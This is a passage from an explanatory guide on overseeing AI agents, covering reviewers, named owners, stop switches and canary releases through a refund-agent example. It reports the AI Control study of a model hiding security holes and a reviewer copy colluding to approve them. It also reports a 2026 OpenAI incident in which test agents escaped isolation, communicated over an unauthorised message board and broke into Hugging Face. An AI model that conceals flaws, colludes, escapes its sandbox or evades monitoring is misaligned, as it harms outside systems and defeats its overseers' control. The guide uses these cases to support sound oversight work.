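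A technician installing new code on the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market missed one of them. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth started running Power Peg.

Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares and had not retested Power Peg afterwards, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

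No second technician had reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a review. The firm agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

This case is good evidence for a simple second check, especially before a change that can move money, but much weaker evidence for a separate review department. The technician apparently made an honest slip, without bad incentives or misconduct, and a colleague at the next desk or a script could have compared the eight servers. But a second technician working from the same incomplete list of servers would have missed the same one, which is the correlated case in the formula.

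Knight had other weaknesses besides the missing check. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, engineers removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which activated Power Peg there as well. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that the regulator also faulted the firm for lacking controls to halt a system that was behaving abnormally. A single disaster can show how a missing check matters without showing how often such checks succeed.

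### External approval in the DORA surveys

Surveys of many organisations are less favourable to outside approval. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now part of Google, asks people who build and run software about their practices and results. *Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, compared teams that approved changes in different ways. Some needed approval from an external body, such as a manager or a change advisory board (a committee that considers proposed changes).

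Teams that needed external approval took longer to deliver changes, released less often and recovered more slowly from failures. External approval did not correlate with the change failure rate, the share of changes that cause a problem in production. Similarly, DORA's 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report found that respondents whose organisations required external approval were 2.6 times as likely to be among the lowest performers, and it found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failures.

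Before a company creates a review committee, it should consider whether the committee is likely to find faults that the builders missed. A board that meets once a week and reads a one-page form for each change has little chance of doing so, and it will delay every release. Delay can add risk if teams respond by combining many small changes into one large release, because it is then harder to tell which change caused a failure.

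The surveys do not show that approval caused the poor results. An organisation with fragile old systems might release slowly and also create an approval board because of past failures. Respondents reported their own practices and results, and most described conventional software, not AI agents.

The change failure rate also gives every failure the same weight. A misplaced button and Knight Capital's loss each count as one failed change. If a review prevented one catastrophe in 10,000 changes, a survey would be very unlikely to detect the benefit. The measure is also a poor guide to fraud, since a successful fraud may never appear as a failure.

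*Accelerate* reports that teams using peer review, in which another developer examines a change, performed better at delivery than teams with external approval. Teams with no approval process also outperformed those with external approval. This supports keeping routine changes away from a board, but it doesn't show how many faults peer review catches. DORA recommends combining peer review with automated tests, partly because a second developer's approval separates duties without a committee.

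In the surveys, requiring approval only for high-risk changes did not correlate with delivery performance. This is mildly encouraging for a shop that uses automated checks for a new email closing and saves its independent reviewer for changes like a higher refund limit. It gives no reason to expect the policy to slow the shop down much. The surveys do not show whether the review makes high-risk changes safer. The shop would have to learn that from its own record of faults found and missed.

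### AI models as reviewers

An AI reviewer could avoid much of the delay, because a model can read 30,000 shadow requests overnight. Language models have also made it affordable again to write many versions of a program, and the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes that people have begun experimenting with this. Both uses depend on errors being independent, the assumption that Knight and Leveson tested, and recent studies suggest that it fails for AI models too.

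In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues examined more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random choices among the wrong answers would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

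Suppose the refund agent makes 100 mistakes, and a second model, working out each case on its own, gets 50 of the same cases wrong. If the models choose among several refund amounts and their wrong answers match in 60% of those 50 cases, the shop will see a disagreement in 20 and overlook 30. If the models can only pay or refuse, their wrong decisions always match, so the shop will overlook all 50.

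*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) found that as models became more capable, their mistakes became more similar. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Later that year, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai, Li and colleagues) reported that different models often wrote strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests with many possible good answers. These experiments used models that are now old, and they did not measure how well one agent reviews another. Even so, they give a company good reason to measure the overlap between its own models instead of assuming there is none.

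A model may also favour its own work. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than human judges did, while Claude-v1 favoured its own by about 25 points. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers considered their data too limited to settle the question. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that training models to recognise their own text also strengthened their preference for it.

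Some of this preference is deserved, because a strong model's answer may be better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2025) separated deserved preference from bias by using tasks with answers that software could check. Stronger models were more often right to prefer their own answers, but when their answers were wrong, they favoured them more strongly than weaker models did. Having the model reason at length before giving a verdict reduced the problem. A reviewer's job is to catch wrong answers, so the refund agent's own model is a poor choice as its only judge.

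The equivalent of misconduct is a model that deliberately lets a harmful action through. Greenblatt, Shlegeris, Sachan and colleagues (2023) studied this possibility in *AI Control*. They treated GPT-4 as a programmer that might try to hide a security hole in its code, and GPT-3.5 as a weaker model that would not. People could check only a small share of the code. A second copy of GPT-4 acting as the reviewer might recognise the hidden flaw and approve it anyway. The researchers therefore mixed in code with flaws they had planted, so that a colluding reviewer would risk exposing itself by approving them. They also tested the weaker model as a reviewer. Their methods did substantially better than simple baselines, which is another case where a less capable but more independent check can be useful.

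A model from a different developer is therefore a better second reviewer than a copy of the agent's own model, but the shop shouldn't multiply their miss rates as though they were independent. It can estimate how much their misses overlap by having people check a sample. Suppose an AI reviewer examines 2,000 of the refund agent's proposals, rejects 100 and approves 1,900. Staff check all 100 rejections and find 40 real mistakes. They then check 300 randomly chosen approvals, without seeing the reviewer's reasons, and find six mistakes, or 2%.

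This implies that the AI reviewer missed about 38 mistakes among the 1,900 approvals, or about half of the roughly 78 the agent made in all. Because the sample contains only six missed mistakes, the true share could be from about a quarter to two-thirds. The shop can narrow the range by continuing the checks for several weeks. It can then give the missed cases to a model from another developer and count how many that model catches before paying for it to review everything.

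People can also make the same mistakes as each other, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did when they failed on the same hard cases. If the refund policy is ambiguous, the clerks who review the sample may misread it in the same way as both models. Whoever wrote the policy should therefore review some of the sample, and the shop should compare the results with later complaints and disputed payments.

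## Named owners: who answers for an agent and who can stop it

An independent reviewer's work ends with a decision, but the refund agent may run for years afterwards. If it starts issuing duplicate refunds at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the reviewer is asleep and the builders may have moved to another project, so the named owner has to stop the agent.

### What an owner needs

Suppose the shop makes the head of its refunds team the agent's owner. This person need not write code, but should know what the agent may do, which cases it gets wrong and what an ordinary day looks like. An owner who knows that the average refund is $40 will recognise an average of $190 as a fault.

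The owner must be able to stop the agent without asking anyone. If a stop needs a director's approval, the agent keeps making payments until the director responds. The owner also needs a working switch and practice using it. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people about AI systems in general. Of these, 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt one after a security incident, and 32% believed it would take an hour or less. The shop can find out how long a stop takes by having the owner stop the agent every few months and timing it.

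Someone has to do the work while the agent is off. If the shop has dismissed its clerks, stopping the agent leaves 2,000 customers a day without an answer, and the owner will hesitate to do it. The shop therefore has to keep enough clerks to take over, or decide in advance how long a queue it will accept.

The owner should be able to stop the agent without anyone else's approval but need a second person's agreement to restart it. A needless stop delays work by a few hours, whereas a mistaken restart repeats the fault.

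Alerts have to reach the owner even outside the office. Suppose the agent starts paying the maximum on every request at 6 p.m. Friday, and the owner doesn't see the alert in their office inbox until 9 a.m. Monday. In those 63 hours, the agent handles about 5,250 requests and pays out $1.05 million. If the alert rings the owner's phone and the owner stops the agent within 15 minutes, the loss is about $4,200.

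The owner won't always be reachable, so they need a deputy who has the same access, knows the agent equally well and takes holidays in different weeks. If neither responds, software should stop the payments. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), similarly recommends denying an agent's actions by default when its human supervisors are unreachable.

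Finally, a handover rule determines who takes over when the owner changes jobs. The new owner should read the review file, stop the agent once in a rehearsal, and then accept the role in writing. Without the rehearsal, the shop may discover during an emergency that the new owner's password does not work.

### The owner, the builder, the reviewer and the user

Several people share responsibility for an agent, and they answer for different things:

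| Role | In the refund shop | Answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of the refunds team | Whether the agent should be running, and how quickly someone deals with a fault |
| Builder | The engineers | Whether the agent works as its file describes |
| Reviewer | A member of the compliance staff | Whether the evidence supports a promotion |
| User | A clerk who gives the agent a batch of requests | Whether the task is suitable, and reporting anything odd |

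PwC Singapore, an accounting and consulting firm, divides the work similarly in its case study in the Singapore framework, which covers agents that draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the system serves a legitimate need and remains accountable for its responsible use and for human oversight. A separate team builds and monitors the system, technology-risk staff advise on controls, and users check each draft before relying on it. Because the risk staff only advise, a company that copied this arrangement would still need a reviewer with the power to refuse a release.

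The head of refunds is probably a better owner for a refunds agent than the engineer who built it. The engineer understands the agent best, but engineers change projects and may not know that a new returns policy has made half the agent's instructions wrong. The head of refunds would know that on the first day. In a very small company, one person may have to both build and own the agent, which makes it more important that the reviewer and the deputy are other people.

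An agent's owner should not also be its reviewer, because the owner's team saves hours of work if the agent goes live. The owner has the same incentive after release, when stopping the agent means extra work for the team. Software should therefore stop the agent for the most serious faults, such as paying for one order twice, without waiting for the owner's judgement.

Users control only what they ask for. The clerk who gives the agent a batch of requests cannot see its permissions or failure record, and a customer who writes to it knows even less. IMDA suggests, as a rule of thumb, that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. This rule limits the damage careless users can do, but does not make them answerable for the agent's faults.

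Companies have not settled on who should answer for an agent's actions. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, 28% said security or IT was responsible when an agent did something unintended, 25% named development or engineering, 18% named business or product owners, and 15% were unsure. A company can reasonably choose any of these departments, as long as it does so before an incident and names a person in that department.

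### Registries and identities

A company with one agent can remember who owns it, but a company with 200 needs a registry, a central list that links every agent to a person. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* warns that if a company does not manage its agents' life cycles, the collection becomes "a graveyard of undocumented services with forgotten owners". Without a registry, staff have only their memories to tell them which stage each agent has reached. AWS wants the registry to record each agent's identifier, life-cycle stage, owner, dependencies and capabilities, along with data on its operation. It divides an agent's life into five stages, each with its own entry conditions and approvals:

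| AWS's stage | Meaning | The refund agent | What its owner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Serves no live traffic | Sandbox tests | Agrees its purpose and limits |
| Pilot | Limited live use, closely monitored | 100 requests a day | Answers alerts and decides whether to request more traffic |
| Production | Full use | 2,000 requests a day | Checks permissions and rehearses the stop |
| Deprecated | Awaiting removal, with no new connections | A newer agent is taking over | Finds out what still depends on it |
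| Decommissioned | Out of service | Payment access revoked | Confirms that its old credentials no longer work |

The shadow run does not clearly belong to any of these stages. The agent serves nobody during it, as in development, but it reads real customers' orders. The shop should give the shadow run its own entry in the registry, with an owner who is responsible for the personal data.

AWS does not include permissions in its list of registry fields, and a company should add them. IMDA recommends one central system that tracks every agent's identity and permissions. If the shop learns that its payment service has a flaw, it can then search for every agent that can move money and call their owners. Without a permissions field, someone has to search each system separately.

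The registry works only if each agent has its own identity. If the refund agent shares an account with a program that updates stock levels every night, the log cannot show which of them made a payment, and disabling the account stops both. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that shared accounts are common. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 43% of organisations ran agents under shared or generic service accounts, 31% ran them under a human user's identity, and 36% gave them dedicated identities (organisations could choose more than one answer). Only 32% could very clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's.

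### When the owner leaves

When an agent's owner resigns, the effect depends on whose identity the agent uses. If the refund agent runs under the owner's personal account, it stops working when the IT department closes that account, unless someone keeps the former employee's account open. If the agent has its own identity, it continues to pay refunds, but its alerts go to a phone that nobody at the shop answers.

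AWS recommends reviewing all agents every quarter, so an agent could be without an owner for almost three months before anyone noticed. That may be tolerable for an agent that summarises public help pages, but not for one that pays out money. The shop can avoid most of this delay by connecting the registry to its staff records. When the head of refunds gives notice, the software would tell the deputy, who becomes the owner on the day the head leaves. If nobody has formally accepted the role within two weeks, the agent loses its payment permission and the clerks take over.

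Permissions that expire are another safeguard. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. In its case study in the Singapore framework, the human resources director issues the agent a new digital credential before each monthly cycle. The credential states which employees' records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. If the director left and nobody replaced them, the agent would have no authority to run the next payroll. Staff would notice quickly, and the disruption would be a much smaller problem than a payroll agent that nobody supervises.

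A company should shut down some agents when their owners leave. AWS's procedure for decommissioning an agent revokes its permissions, removes its resources, updates the registry and notifies the systems that depend on it. The company should find those systems before it switches the agent off, or the shutdown may break another team's work.

### How many agents have no owner

Surveys give very different answers about who is responsible for agents, partly because they ask different questions. The most direct evidence comes from a Cloud Security Alliance survey, reported by Baron, which asked who was primarily responsible for agents' identity and access. Security teams were responsible in 28% of organisations, development or engineering in 21%, and IT in 19%, while 9% had no clear owner. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, sponsored the survey.

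The 9% is about 20 of the 228 respondents. Even if they were a random sample, the true figure could be between about 5% and 13%. The question was about departments, so an organisation that answered "security" may still have no named person responsible for a particular agent.

Ivanti, which sells IT management software, surveyed 1,500 IT professionals in six countries in early 2026. Ivanti's *Scaling AI in IT Operations* (2026) reports that 85% said every AI agent and workflow had an accountable owner, but only 42% said that accountability was clear. If both figures are right, at least half of those who reported owners did not think accountability was clear. However, Ivanti's press release (2026) describes the 85% as those with "AI policies or oversight mechanisms in place", which is a much weaker claim, so the figure is poor evidence that most agents have owners.

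At the other extreme, IT Brief UK reports a survey by Gravitee, another software vendor, in which 7% of organisations had named a single person accountable for their AI agents' behaviour. Some chose the chief information officer, and others the chief data officer or chief product officer. These answers suggest that many respondents were thinking of one executive for all agents, so a company with a different owner for each agent might have answered no.

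All of these surveys also miss agents that the respondents do not know about. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in April that 82% of organisations in another of its surveys had unknown agents in their systems. The security company Token Security commissioned this survey of 418 professionals, according to the payments news site The Paypers. Vendors that sell a remedy have a reason to publish alarming numbers, and people who answer such surveys may be unusually interested in the problem. Still, the surveys suggest that unclear ownership is common enough for a company to check its own agents. It can pick 20 at random, call each owner, and ask them to stop the agent.

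### Why one name may work better than five

When an agent has a named owner, staff who notice a fault know whom to call without first working out which team the agent belongs to. Naming one person also helps counter diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people to be less likely to act on a warning if they believe others have received it too.

The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated it in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students in New York sat in separate rooms and took turns talking over an intercom about personal problems. Each participant heard what sounded like another student having a seizure. The other voices were all recordings, and the groups differed only in how many people the participant believed were listening.

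| Who the participant believed could hear | Participants | Reported it before the seizure ended | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the participant | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| The participant and one other | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| The participant and four others | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone in the first group eventually reported the emergency, but only 62% of those who believed four others were listening did. Those who stayed in their rooms were still concerned. Many were trembling or sweating, and when the experimenter came in, they asked whether the victim was all right.

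The percentages describe individuals, whereas a victim cares whether anybody helps. If five people each had a 31% chance of reporting the seizure in time, and acted independently, the chance of at least one report would be:

1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 0.84

So five listeners would have been about as likely to produce a report as one person who felt solely responsible. Similarly, a company that sends its alerts to five people may gain nothing over sending them to one. The Knight Capital staff who ignored 97 warning emails may have had the same problem.

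The groups were small, and the participants were strangers who had no training for the situation and could not find out what the others were doing. Results are more encouraging when people can see each other. In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Philpot, Liebst, Levine and colleagues examined security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten conflicts, and help was more likely when more people were present.

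An alert sent to five phones resembles the intercom experiment, because each recipient has to guess whether the others are acting. The shop can change this by calling the owner first, showing everyone whether the owner has responded, and calling the deputy if there is no response within a few minutes. Several people can still watch the agent, as long as one of them knows that responding is their job.

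### When accountability improves judgement

An owner who expects to answer for the agent might also make better decisions about it. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that it sometimes makes people think more carefully, and sometimes makes them defensive or eager to please.

People were most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves. It also helped if they did not know their audience's views, and if the audience was well informed, wanted accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared more about how they reached the decision than how it turned out.

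The organization should appoint the owner before the builders ask to move the agent to the next release stage, because someone who takes over a running agent after publicly supporting it will tend to defend that choice. If the owner reports to a director who obviously wants the agent to succeed, it is easiest to say that the agent is doing well. It would be better for the owner to meet monthly with someone from compliance who understands the logs.

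The condition about process is the easiest to get wrong. A bonus for the number of refunds the agent handles rewards the owner for leaving it on, and punishing the owner for every wrong refund gives them a reason to hide mistakes. The shop can instead judge the owner on whether they read the alerts, checked the permissions and stopped the agent when the agreed limits required it. An owner can do all of this well even in a month when the agent makes an expensive mistake.

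Neither Darley and Latané's experiment nor Lerner and Tetlock's review tested named owners for AI agents. Their findings make it plausible that naming an owner helps, and doing so takes little effort, but they cannot show how many incidents this prevents.

### The moral crumple zone

A named owner can also be a convenient person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares a person with limited control over an automated system to a car's crumple zone. The crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the person absorbs the blame for the system's failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

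One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but blaming only the pilots ignores that long reliance on automation had left them with little practice in this kind of flying.

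The refund shop could create a crumple zone by accident. Suppose the owner must approve every refund above $100, and there are 600 a day. At one minute each, the approvals would take ten hours, so the owner would soon be approving them unread. The owner's name would then be on every bad payment, even though the owner had no real chance to prevent any of them.

IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives, and two-thirds of the chief information officers and chief technology officers among them said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. The figure probably overstates the problem, because IBM sells products for controlling AI and executives rarely have full control of any large system. It still suggests that many companies are more willing to make executives accountable for AI systems than to give them power over those systems.

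The usual reply is that authority must match responsibility. The head of refunds can fairly answer for ignoring an alert, because they could have stopped the agent. But a director who refuses to pay for weekend cover should answer for a fault that runs all weekend, and engineers should answer for a change they released without telling anyone. The shop should write down who answers for what, and let a prospective owner refuse the role until the stop switch works and there is a deputy.

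This reply only partly answers Elish's objection. No owner can predict everything a language model will do, and the authority to stop an agent helps only after someone notices a problem. The owner should therefore not take the blame for losses before the first alert if the shop agreed to the alert thresholds and accepted that risk. An investigation that only identifies the owner would also miss causes the shop can fix, such as a missing payment limit.

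### Warning signs at OpenAI

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows that people can notice a problem without anyone stopping it. During internal cybersecurity tests, the company's agents escaped their isolation and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that there had been forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to agents using the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

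On 5 July, after an internal software service failed, OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team fixed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The break-in at Hugging Face began within a week. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after another alert.

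The response on 5 July was reasonable for a team that believed it was dealing with an overloaded service and a security hole. Someone who also knew what had happened in late May and on 27 June would have had to ask why the agents kept looking for ways around their restrictions. At least two groups had already seen part of the problem, so more observers would not have solved this. Every such report needed to go to one person. A named owner for the model could have filled that role, although nobody can know whether the owner would have stopped the tests.

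OpenAI acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Its new rules clarify when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Automated alerts now page both researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

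The 30-minute rule may be the most useful of these changes, because it gives staff a default when they are unsure. On 27 June the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert like that one would require a pause, because the agents really were using the message board, so nobody could have shown the alert to be false. The refund shop could adopt the same rule with a shorter limit. The rule would sometimes stop a healthy agent, which would give the clerks a few hours of extra work.

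### What official rules require

Singapore's framework, which is guidance for organisations that deploy agents, treats those organisations and the people who oversee the agents as accountable for what the agents do. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, announced it on 22 January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA published an expanded version in May.

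IMDA suggests dividing responsibility for agents among four groups inside an organisation. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and how staff should escalate problems. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents. Cybersecurity teams set basic protections and test them by attacking the system. Users follow the rules and report faults. For agents from outside suppliers, IMDA advises organisations to include terms on security, performance and data protection in the contract, and to limit an agent's use if the supplier cannot offer adequate controls.

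The framework also recommends checking whether human oversight still works. A company can track how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. Very few rejections or very quick approvals may mean that people have stopped reading what they approve. With this check, the company would notice the problem with the owner who has 600 refunds to approve before a bad payment went out.

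The framework is less strict about naming a person. IMDA says each agent's identity should be tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. But naming a department doesn't settle who takes a call at 2 a.m., and a supervising agent needs a person who answers for it. A company that follows the framework should also record a named owner and a deputy for each agent.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its oversight rules cover only high-risk systems. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think that it presents a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 14 requires the companies that develop high-risk systems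 to design them so that overseers can intervene or stop them.

These duties come close to the reply to Elish, because the law requires companies to give overseers authority and support along with the assignment. They do not require a single owner, so a company could comply with a team of overseers and still have the problem that Darley and Latané found. Article 26 probably would not cover the refund agent, since ordinary refunds are not among the Act's high-risk uses. It would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness.

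Under the original Act, Article 26 would have applied to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Under the EU's Digital Omnibus amendments, it applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

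## Limited live release, monitoring and rollback

Once the refund agent has an owner and a reviewer's approval, it can start issuing refunds to real customers. The shop has to decide how much the agent may do at first, when to stop it, and how to repair any damage.

### Traffic, permissions and autonomy

The shop can widen a live release by sending the agent more requests, by giving it more permissions, or by letting it do more without a person's approval. Each has a different effect if the agent is faulty:

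| What the shop widens | A cautious start | A later step | Effect of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 100 requests a day | 500 requests a day | More wrong refunds |
| Permissions | Refunds of up to $200 | Refunds of up to $500 | Larger wrong refunds |
| Freedom to act without approval | A clerk approves every refund | A clerk approves refunds above $100 | Fewer chances to catch a mistake before the money leaves |

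It is safer to loosen one restriction at a time. If the shop raises the traffic and drops the approvals at the same time, and the complaint rate then doubles, nobody can tell which change was responsible. The risks also multiply, so doubling both the number of requests and the payment limit quadruples the largest possible daily loss.

Lonkar lists other limits a team can set, including which customers the agent serves, how many tool calls it may make and how long it may run. A limit of 20 tool calls per request would stop a refund agent that keeps retrying a failed payment. Limiting the share of traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises. Lonkar suggests a shadow run or approval of each action may be more suitable than live execution if an agent can change records.

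### From candidate to committed version

In Lonkar's framework, a version of an agent passes through four states. It starts as a "candidate", which the builders have frozen, and becomes "audit-passed" when it meets the statistical and governance requirements. In the "canary" state, it acts for real within limits. If it then meets criteria the team set before the release, it becomes "committed", and the team keeps it as the regular version. If it fails, the incumbent version takes over again.

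Keeping "audit-passed" separate from "committed" makes it clear that an agent approved for a trial has not yet been approved for continued use. The refund clerks remain the incumbent throughout the canary release.

A canary release needs a stop condition and someone with explicit authority to stop it. For the refund agent, the shop might stop the release if:

- the agent pays for any order twice;
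- it pays out more than $8,000 in a day, about twice the expected amount for 100 requests;
- clerks reverse more than eight of its last 100 decisions.

Software can apply all of these, and the named owner handles anything the list does not cover, such as a journalist calling about a strange email. Lonkar also wants a record of the release that includes the exact versions, the start and end times, the number of requests handled, any alerts and the reason for any rollback. The number of requests matters because a release with no errors is weak evidence of reliability if the agent handled only 40 requests.

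The framework has no intermediate steps between the canary release and full use. A shop that goes from 100 requests a day to 2,000 should treat each increase as a new gate. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a scheme that places independent review after the canary release and before wider use. The refund shop could add a short second review at that point, when the reviewer can examine real payments and complaints. Lonkar has not tested the four states on a working agent.

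Sure describes five readiness levels, which concern how much an agent may do:

| Level | What the agent may do | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0, experimental | Work only in a sandbox | Handles invented orders |
| 1, assisted | Find and summarise approved information | Summarises an order for the clerk |
| 2, supervised | Prepare actions for a person to approve | Drafts a refund and waits |
| 3, controlled | Carry out limited actions within set limits | Pays up to $200 by itself |
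| 4, assured | Carry out approved workflows under continuous monitoring, with regular reviews | Handles all ordinary refunds |

A company can use both Lonkar's states and Sure's levels, because the states track one version of an agent and the levels describe the agent's freedom. A refund agent could stay at Level 2 for years while a dozen versions of it pass from candidate to committed. Sure advises most companies to begin with Levels 1 and 2 and to require a formal evaluation for high-risk agents at Levels 3 and 4. This advice is sensible, but it is based on illustrative cases rather than a comparison of companies that started at different levels.

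### What a small release can detect

Suppose the refund agent has met the reviewer's conditions for handling requests of up to $200. It receives 5% of the traffic, or 100 requests a day, so at most $20,000 a day is at stake, instead of $400,000 with full traffic.

Now suppose it makes a serious error on 0.1% of requests. At full traffic, that would be two errors a day. The chance of seeing none in a seven-day release is:

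0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50

A small release therefore limits harm much better than it finds rare faults. The shop has only an even chance of discovering the fault that week, but the expected damage is 0.7 errors, or at most $140, compared with 14 errors and up to $2,800 at full traffic.

The chance of seeing at least one error depends on how common the fault is and how long the release lasts:

| True rate of the fault | After 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
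|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 7% | 26% |

These figures hold only if staff recognise every error. Customers complain when the agent refuses a fair claim, but few will report that it paid them too much. Some complaints also arrive weeks later, after a short release has ended.

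Published advice on the size of a release varies. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes starting new versions on 1–5% of traffic while watching error rates and the share of conversations that go to a person. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. At the refund shop, the second recommendation would cover 100 to 400 requests. By the 3/n rule, even 400 requests without a serious error would be consistent with 15 serious errors a day at full traffic.

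The same percentages give a large company far more evidence. If a service handles a million conversations a day, 1% is 10,000, enough to find a one-in-1,000 fault on the first day. A small business should therefore choose the number of requests it needs and work out the percentage from that.

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) recommends sending about 10% of traffic to a new version, because a change that does well on prepared tests may fail on unusual real documents. That is a good reason for a live release, but the release will reveal those failures only if enough unusual documents arrive. The refund shop could run the new version on 100 requests a day for a week to find common faults, then on 500 a day for six days to collect another 3,000 requests.

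### Why daily checks raise false alarms

To judge the live release, the shop has to compare the agent with the clerks on similar work. If staff send the agent only the easy requests, it will look better than it is. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix treats a canary release as an experiment, randomly assigning users or traffic to the old or new version. The shop can likewise assign requests at random to the agent or the clerks.

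Both groups should come from the same days. Comparing the agent's December results with the clerks' October results would mix up the agent's mistakes with the effects of the Christmas rush. Even a simultaneous comparison can go out of date if requests keep changing. This problem has received little formal study, according to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026).

Suppose the agent and the clerks are equally good, and the shop compares them with a statistical test. If someone runs the test once, at the end of the release, it has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a difference. If the manager instead runs it every evening and stops the release at the first reported difference, the chance of a false alarm grows with each test. With ten independent tests, it would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

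The real figure is lower because each evening's test includes the data from earlier evenings. Spotify's explanation of this mistake, *peeking problem*, puts the risk at about 14% for five checks. Miller's *How Not To Run an A/B Test* gives a worst-case example in which testing after every observation raises the risk to 26.1%.

A sequential test corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. The simplest version divides the 5% among the planned checks. With seven daily checks, the shop would raise an alarm only for a result that chance would produce less than about 0.7% of the time (5% ÷ 7), which keeps the total risk of a false alarm at or below 5%. A group sequential test also has a number of checks set in advance, but it can be less strict because it accounts for the data they share.

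If the shop does not know how long it will keep checking, it can use a shrinking allowance. On day j, the permitted risk is:

5% × 6 / (π² × j²)

This gives 3.0% on the first day, 0.8% on the second and 0.3% on the third. However long the checks continue, the allowances never add up to more than 5%. Lonkar uses this kind of series to divide the permitted errors among successive candidates. Lindon and colleagues' method goes further by letting engineers check after every new piece of data without raising the total risk above the chosen level. They developed it after finding that Netflix's developers repeatedly ran tests designed for a single use.

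With this protection, a sequential test may take longer to confirm a small problem than a single test at a well-chosen time. Sequential testing still suits live releases because a serious problem can end the release early. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) points out that customers in a canary release suffer from its faults until someone stops it.

Daily checks can also make the agent look better than it is. If the builders check every evening and ask for more traffic on the first day the agent beats the clerks, they may be acting on a lucky result. Before the release begins, the shop should set either a date for deciding whether to increase traffic or a sequential testing rule for making that decision.

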